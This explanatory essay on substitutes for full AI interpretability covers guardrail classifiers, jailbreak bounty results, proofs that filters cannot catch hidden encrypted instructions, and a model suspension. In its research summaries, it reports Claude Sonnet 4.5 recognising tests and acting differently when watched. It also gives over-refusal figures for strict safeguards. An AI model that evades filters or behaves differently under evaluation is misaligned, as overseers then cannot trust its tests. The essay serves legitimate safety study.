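# Guardrails, Retrieved Context and Limited Interrogation as Substitutes for Full Interpretability of AI Systems

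## What would full interpretability be, and why do people look for substitutes?

Large language models power chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of customer-service desks. The companies that build them know how they trained them and can record every number the models compute, but nobody can yet turn those numbers into a complete account of why a model produced one output and not another. Research on interpretability aims to provide that account. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand a model's inner workings. In the meantime, developers, users and regulators rely on three partial measures. Guardrails are checks around a model that block or escalate bad inputs and outputs. Context generation supplies the documents an answer should rest on and usually displays them. Limited interrogation means examining a few internal signals or questioning the model. How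 well these measures can substitute for full interpretability depends on what full interpretability would provide.

### What a language model computes

A hypothetical insurer puts an assistant on its website to answer policyholders' questions about claims. The assistant runs on a large language model that the insurer rents from a developer. A customer writes that a pipe behind her kitchen wall dripped for months, and asks whether her policy covers the ruined floor. The assistant replies that it does not, because the policy excludes gradual leaks.

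To produce that reply, the system cuts the customer's message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into numbers. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that the numbers then pass through layers of artificial neurons until the final layer produces one new token. The system adds this token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, points out that the system picks each word at random from among the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers.

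A model's weights are values that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. They determine how each layer transforms its input. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters, most of them weights. Activations are the values a model computes while processing a particular text. A neuron is a single unit within a layer. It combines its inputs according to its weights, applies a simple function and outputs one number, its activation.

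Anyone who holds the weights can follow all of this arithmetic, but it doesn't show why the assistant gave its answer. In ordinary software, somebody wrote the rule. An older claims program might have had a line that refused any leak lasting more than 14 days, and an auditor could find and read it. The assistant has no such line, because training adjusted billions of weights until the model predicted text well, and some procedure for handling leak clauses formed along the way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, cites his co-founder Chris Olah in describing generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". An engineer could print every activation behind the word "not" in the assistant's reply and still be unable to tell whether it came from the policy wording, the customer's mention of months, or a general tendency to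 refuse learned from other insurance texts.

### Interpretability and explainability

Policy papers mostly use the word "explainability" and academic papers "interpretability", often for the same thing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues separate the two. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, which answers a "why" question, such as why the model recommended accepting a credit application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, which answers how the model arrived at the output. They note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology assigned the two questions the other way round in 2023, so readers who use both banking guidance and American standards have to check which definitions apply. The definitions of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suit language models better because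 they allow for a system that comes with explanations even though nobody understands its inner workings.

On this view, an interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse does not hold. A decision tree is interpretable by construction because it reaches its result through a chain of if-then rules. For a black box, people rely on explanations produced after the result. One common form names the smallest change that would have altered the result. For example, a customer whose claim for a damaged floor was refused might be told that the policy would have covered it if the pipe had burst suddenly. The customer can use that explanation, and it may be correct about the policy, but it may have little to do with what happened inside the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this among the known limits of such techniques, and add that a misleading explanation can look plausible. Researchers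 use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated reason reflects what caused the output. Interpretability and explainability are both matters of degree, so a supervisor asked whether a model has either may well answer "yes, to a certain extent".

### What a complete account would deliver

Full interpretability would be an account of a model's internal computation complete enough to predict its behaviour in new situations and to rule out hidden behaviour. No one has achieved this for a large language model.

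Prediction was part of the original motivation for interpretability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early Anthropic paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed that creators and users keep discovering capabilities in a model years after its training. They hoped that reverse engineering might explain existing safety problems and even anticipate those of models not yet built. Testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, so the insurer can run a thousand questions about leaking pipes and learn little about how the model would answer a customer with a leaking aquarium.

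Full interpretability would also change how developers fix models. Developers currently adjust a model, watch what it does and adjust again, without knowing why the adjustment worked. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an alternative in which engineers would find the parts responsible for cheating or deception and turn them down. A small version of this already exists. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had located a group of neurons in its Claude Sonnet model that corresponded to unsafe code. The model wrote code with an exploitable bug when researchers stimulated the group, and harmless code when they suppressed it.

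People affected by AI decisions also need explanations. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as a case where the law requires decisions to be explainable, so opacity blocks the use of AI outright. A complete account of the computation would not solve this by itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once, so someone would have to compress the account before a customer could use it. Any compression would make the reason she receives differ from the computation that took place.

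The most demanding item is proof that a hidden behaviour is absent. Suppose the assistant had acquired a tendency to refuse claims from people who write as if they would never appeal. An investigator could show that the tendency exists with one clear case, but ruling it out would mean accounting for everything that could produce it. Amodei similarly argues that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, and that the only way to find one is by trial. Asking the model doesn't help when the worry is deceit, and he compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Olah told TIME that with real understanding "we might be able to say when these models actually are safe", as opposed to when they only appear safe.

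Partial knowledge of an AI system helps people predict its behavior, repair it and explain its decisions, more or less in proportion to how much they know. It helps far less in proving that the system contains nothing dangerous, because the dangerous part may be in whatever remains unexplained.

### How far the field has got

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, began with image models. According to Amodei, researchers between 2014 and 2020 found neurons that represented recognisable things, and sometimes found how those neurons were connected. For example, a car detector responded to active wheel detectors below the body of the car. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to unrelated things. A famous one responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Because there were so many of these neurons, Anthropic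 (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but ten neurons form 45 pairs and could represent 45 concepts instead of ten. The scheme works only when few concepts are present at a time, because overlapping pairs are ambiguous. If neurons 1, 2 and 3 all fire, the text may contain a cat and a chair, or a cat and some bread.

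The general version uses directions instead of pairs. The activations of *n* neurons define an *n*-dimensional space, which has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles but many more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept is one of these directions and few are active at once, they interfere only slightly. But the activation of any single neuron then reflects a mix of concepts. Researchers have produced superposition in small artificial networks, but it is less certain how much it explains large ones. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one of at least four explanations for it.

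If concepts are spread across neurons, researchers have to separate them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features", each ideally corresponding to one concept. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those features would cover about 3 percent of the model's concepts or less.

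Identifying individual features does not show how they combine. In 2025 two Anthropic papers, by Ameisen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, introduced attribution graphs, which show this for a particular prompt. Each node is an active feature, each link records how much one feature contributed to another, and the last node is the output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the method on a mechanism that was already known. But each graph describes only one prompt and relies on a trained approximation of the model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions.

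Enthusiasm then faded. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no apparent connection to God.

### The dispute over feasibility

In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued that interpretability research is urgent. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, something like an MRI scan for AI. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for humanity not to understand how such systems work. Anthropic's own target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even this optimistic target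 falls short of full interpretability, because it covers most problems rather than all of them. Anthropic also hopes to gain a commercial advantage from this research, which is a reason to read the forecast with some care.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, moved away from near-complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk on 1 December 2025 (Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). His main example was work at Anthropic to which, he said, such reverse engineering had contributed nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored zero on tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on prompts saying that it was in a test and on prompts saying that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference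 while the model ran. The model stopped treating the evaluation as an evaluation, and the tests became informative again.

His team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but much simpler tools were better at detecting or manipulating concepts that researchers could already name. The team now chooses objective tasks on current models as proxies for safety goals. About two weeks into an exploratory line of work, it aims to check whether the work has led to such a task. This is one group's experience, but its members had good reason to want the ambitious programme to succeed.

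The argument reopened on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks he misread the neuron, and that it detects a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car. In language models, he finds neurons that develop offshoots of their original function, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent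 are not yet understood.

His own project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in 2023. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that this figure is not comparable to the 90 percent, although some readers saw a leap from one to the other. GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, allows a closer comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large increase, though better tools and a different criterion both contributed to it.

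Earlier work had given some support for reading neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description in terms of neurons needs no more active parts than one in terms of autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with activity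 simulated from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage, but that figure applies only to strong activations. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Nanda called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported. His deeper objection, in the Hindustan Times article, is that labeling individual neurons doesn't rule out harmful combinations. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks both look innocent, but the two firing together could be part of a harmful plan.

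Larger models may have parts that are easier to name but outputs that take longer to explain, if the results of one pseudonymous, unreviewed study hold up. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

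Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, take an intermediate position. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer, and that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

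Cammarata may well be right that the field gave up on neurons too early. But his evidence is mostly about labeling individual neurons, which does not yet let us predict what they do together. His own estimate also leaves about 2 percent of neurons unexplained, which would be about 6,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a tiny model by current standards.

### Three substitutes, by where they act

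The insurer has to decide about its assistant now and could not do the research anyway. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial firms generally lack the resources to build their own language models, and outside providers may be reluctant to explain how theirs work. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

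A guardrail works outside the model. The insurer might run every message and reply through a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and send a human claims handler any reply that promises a payment. The check works the same way whatever led the model to write the promise.

Context generation acts on the model's input. In its usual form, retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the customer's policy, puts the most relevant passages into the prompt and displays them beside the answer. The customer can read the exclusion for gradual leaks and judge whether it applies to her leak, but she can't see whether that clause caused the refusal.

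Limited interrogation examines part of the model's internal state, or the model's own account of its reasoning. The developer could train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, to flag replies where the model's internal state suggests that it is guessing. Anyone can ask the assistant why it refused, or read the working it writes before its answer if the developer makes that visible. The insurer can question the model directly but has no access to the weights, so it depends on the developer for anything in the activations.

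## How do guardrails work, and how much can they guarantee?

Guardrails are the easiest of the three substitutes to adopt, because the insurer can put them around a rented model without access to its weights. The protection they give depends mostly on how often they err and how hard somebody is trying to get past them.

### One request through a guarded system

Suppose the customer with the leaking pipe writes back. A plumber has told her that the pipe burst on 3 March, and she asks whether the insurer will now pay for the floor. Her message first passes through fixed rules written in ordinary code. One deletes card numbers and another rejects messages over a certain length. An input classifier then scores the message for each category the insurer wants to keep out, such as threats or attempts to access other customers' data. The scores are low, so the message reaches the model.

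As the model writes its reply, an output classifier scores the growing text. "Thank you for the update" scores below the threshold. A few words later the reply reads "we will pay for", the score for promises of payment crosses the threshold, and the system stops sending text to her screen. The insurer can set the system to block the reply and show a standard apology, rewrite the reply to explain the claims process without promising anything, or escalate the exchange to a human claims handler. Some developers instead reroute the request to another model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A customer whose message triggers a false alarm loses much less from a reroute or a short wait for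 a human than from a refusal.

Fixed rules do exactly what their author wrote, so an auditor can read them, but a rule that matches "we will pay" misses "expect the money on Friday". A classifier trained on examples can catch both, though its dividing line is in its weights, where an auditor can't read it like a written rule, and moving the line means retraining. Another kind of guardrail uses a model that judges the text against a written policy supplied with each check, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025. The insurer could change such a guardrail by editing a paragraph, but it usually costs more to run per check than a small classifier.

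Trained classifiers and policy models are neural networks too, so nobody can fully explain their decisions either. They are easier to trust than the model they guard because their job is narrower. A classifier outputs a score, and the insurer can compare thousands of those scores with human reviewers' judgments.

### How a list of rules becomes a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) is the most detailed published account of building such a guardrail for a commercial chatbot. The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that an amateur would need many detailed answers in a row and could not check any of them, so a jailbreak that works occasionally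 is much less dangerous than one that works nearly every time.

The researchers first write a list, called a constitution, of what the classifier should allow and what it should catch. For chemistry, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the restricted side includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions across all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Software then produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and recasting them in known jailbreak styles. A further model generates new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless exchanges, then take an existing language model and train it further for this task on the whole collection, which is called fine-tuning. If a new danger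 appears, they edit the list and run the process again.

The list includes permitted content to limit wrongful refusals. A classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. An insurer could write its own list, with "explaining why an exclusion applies" as permitted and "promising a payment" as forbidden. Anyone can read such a list to learn what the classifier is supposed to do, but checking whether it does so requires testing.

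The output classifier has the harder task, because it has to judge an answer that the model hasn't finished. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. In use, the system cuts the answer off the first time the score crosses the threshold and can't take the cut back, so the score that matters is the highest one so far. Training therefore moves gradually from the current score to the highest. If *s* is the current score and *m* is the highest up to that point, the prediction is

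(1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × *m*

and *w* climbs from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Starting with *s* keeps the training stable, because every position in the text contributes to it. Ending with *m* matches the way the classifier will work once it is guarding a real chatbot.

### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues report on two systems, and their best figures should not be combined. One was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it (red-teaming) through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. The prize was up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. None showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even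 half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to succeed at first, but the classifier had correctly flagged the output and the system had kept sending text afterwards, up to 128 tokens of it.

In exchange for this strength, the prototype refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a commercial product.

The later system used smaller classifiers and a list confined to chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. But these attempts came from an automated test set, including 5,681 built with techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The set was fixed,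 whereas a person would change approach after a failure. The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on how broad the list is. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of production traffic.

Sharma and colleagues also compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a classifier with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks than any of the prompted versions, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a general-purpose model from 2024, so the comparison doesn't establish how well a model built to apply policies would do.

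### A cheap check first, then a costly one

A year later, in the successor paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the earlier design and found ways past it, partly because its output classifier scored answers without the questions. The insurer's guardrail could have the same weakness. "Yes, in full" is a harmless phrase on its own, but it is a promise of payment if the customer has just asked whether the company will pay for her floor. The paper's new "exchange classifier" scores the answer together with the question. The version in the paper used 50 percent more computation than the older pair of classifiers.

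They reduced the added computation with a cascade. In the final version, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes, using activations the model computes anyway. If the score is high, the exchange goes to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Only the combined score can lead to a refusal, so the probe can raise many false alarms that add a little computation without users noticing. On live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal. However, a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier.

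Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
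| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does, a large reduction that is fairly easy to believe. The design also seems to have lasted, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 runs a probe on every request and forwards whatever the probe flags.

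The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate in the table. But at the older design's rate, they would be expected to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and bounties changed over time.

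Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, about a third lower than the 0.073 percent for their own rebuilt version of the older design. They compare their rate with the 0.38 percent from the 2025 paper, which makes the reduction look larger, at almost 90 percent.

No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but expert attackers outside the bounty programme found some with substantial effort. If bounty hunters find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore decent evidence that a system resists attackers like them, but weaker evidence that it resists more skilled ones.

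### Why most blocks can be wrong

How many of a guardrail's refusals are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the refusals are correct.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Suppose a filter with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful requests and also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 9 percent of the roughly 1,095 requests it blocks are harmful.

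In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, better recall hardly changes the share of blocks that are correct. Perfect recall would give 100 correct blocks out of 1,100, which is still about 9 percent. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise the share to 16 percent. For half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could block only about one harmless request in 10,500.

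The same filter's blocks would be correct more often if harmful requests were more common. If one request in a hundred were harmful, about 91 percent of its blocks would be right. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the figure would be 99.9 percent. A vendor could truthfully quote 99.9 percent to the insurer, but that figure would be almost no guide to the filter's accuracy with the insurer's own customers, nearly all of whom ask harmless questions about their floors.

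The same arithmetic would apply to Anthropic's cascade. It flagged about 500 exchanges per million, so if 100 in a million were harmful, only about a fifth of its refusals would be correct even if it caught all of them. That error rate may be acceptable when the danger is a chemical weapon and a wrong refusal leaves a student with one unanswered question. It would be far too high to justify closing accounts or calling the police. A flag is a reason to look more closely at a request, but it rarely proves anything about the person who sent it.

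### What no filter can promise

Better training could reduce both kinds of error, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, in general, a filter can't come with a guarantee.

Their main theorem is about filters on prompts and rests on four assumptions. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, as it must to be affordable, and that the filter's builder can query the model but can't inspect its weights. It also assumes that harmless prompts are highly varied, as they are in real life. Finally, it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

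One such puzzle gives the solver a starting number *r* and a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The solver must square *r* *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. In a small example, *n* is 77, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, and the ten squarings lead to 16. The puzzle's setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so she can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise *r* to the power of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. She divides that exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and calculates 2⁴, which is also 16. With large primes, she can make *t* enormous with little extra work, while every increase makes the solver take longer.

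Given these assumptions, Ball and colleagues show that for some model and some source of malicious prompts, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from innocent ones. The proof constructs both the model and the source. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its tokens. The malicious source replaces those numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted instruction that look just as random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. The constructed model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. The filter would also have to solve the puzzle, but it runs too briefly to do so.

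Other theorems show that even much more powerful filters fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own. Output filters can also fail, even when they have more computing time than the model, although that proof also constructs the standard for what counts as harmful. A filter that edits prompts instead of rejecting them fails if there is a sufficiently robust watermark, a hidden pattern in text that survives editing.

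The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that Claude is one of them or that a model trained in the ordinary way would ever decode hidden instructions like these. It also doesn't estimate how often real filters fail. Ball and colleagues concede that the constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but they answer that contrived weaknesses often become real. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts, once thought artificial, that let a thief take more than $60 million in 2016. The warning is fair, but the comparison is loose, because the thief only had to find a flaw, whereas here the model itself has to decode the message and obey it. The result should therefore worry the insurer most if it has reason to distrust the developer.

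Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. Their proof shows that such filters can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that they aren't worth having. The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but then somebody would have to vouch for the filter, and the insurer might as well use it in place of the model. The theorem also doesn't cover a probe like the one in Anthropic's cascade, because the probe has access to the model's activations, though that alone doesn't mean it would succeed.

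### Making attacks expensive

Anthropic doesn't claim to offer a guarantee. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. It began keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days for this purpose, a policy it says was unpopular with customers.

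Some evidence suggests that guardrails make attacks take more work. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the older design, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one for the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Getting past a guardrail can also make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers applied two known attacks to Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer, which an amateur wouldn't recognize.

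The difficulty for an attacker also multiplies over a long project. Sharma and colleagues describe a case where an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Someone who needs ten detailed answers in a row would get all of them about 0.6 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would make them succeed together, which is why the researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

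The weak point in the argument is that a jailbreak only has to be found once. If the finder publishes it, other attackers can use it without repeating the work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accounts for this in a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which includes how easily somebody could obtain the technique, along with how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for and how much effort it takes to turn into an attack. Making attacks harder is a good strategy where harm takes many steps and the developer can fix vulnerabilities quickly, but it helps much less where a single leaked answer would do the damage.

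### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one bypass took a commercial model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. The guardrails were therefore the main difference between the public product and the one for vetted security specialists.

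Anthropic set its classifiers for Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless, and says it made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, it acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". According to early company data reported by Fortune (2026), at least 95 percent of sessions ran without falling back to the weaker model. Up to one session in twenty therefore had at least one fallback, which is a lot if nearly all users are harmless.

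Anthropic did not tell users when one of its safeguards restricted help with developing advanced language models. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. A user who doesn't know that a guardrail has intervened can't tell whether the model or the guardrail caused a poor answer, and has no reason to appeal.

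On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one.

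Anthropic said that the order gave no specifics and that the bypass was minor. It said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and argued that applying this standard to everybody would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. The government's side is known mostly from press reports. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials acted on national security grounds and that the administration was concerned that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

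The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that Sobhan describes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to a single technique.

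Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but outsiders with access to the other models could check its claim about those models. If the claim is right, the government recalled a product over something that was already widely available. The fix is reassuring only about the technique in the report, because blocking one known bypass 99 percent of the time is very weak evidence that it would stop others.

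Whether a block counts as a false positive depends on what the developer has chosen to forbid, and Anthropic has changed its rules since releasing Fable 5. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* explains that Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules before retraining it. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them.

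### What a guardrail leaves unknown

Suppose the insurer's log shows that its assistant drafted twice as many replies promising payment this week as last week. The output classifier blocked them all, so no customer saw one. The insurer can't tell from the log why the number doubled. The developer may have updated the model, customers may have started phrasing their questions differently, or a storm may have brought in a kind of claim that the model handles badly. The insurer can keep blocking these replies without finding the cause, but it won't know how the same cause affects the replies that get through.

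The assistant might also have a fault that isn't on the list, such as a tendency to refuse people whose writing suggests they would never appeal. In each refusal it would be polite, cite a genuine exclusion and promise nothing, so every check would pass. Ball and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a business plan cuts costs by subtly recommending that clients with certain characteristics be excluded. Adding "unfair refusals" to the list would probably not help much, because the classifier scores one exchange at a time and the unfairness lies in the pattern across many customers. The insurer could find the pattern by comparing refusals across different kinds of customer, but somebody would first have to suspect it and know which customers to compare.

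## What does it prove that an answer comes with sources?

When the insurer's assistant refuses to pay for the customer's floor, it links to clause 14 of her policy, which excludes gradual leaks. She can open the link, although she can't see the guardrails working. But an answer that links to a real clause can still be wrong, or it can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with the clause.

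### From a question to a cited answer

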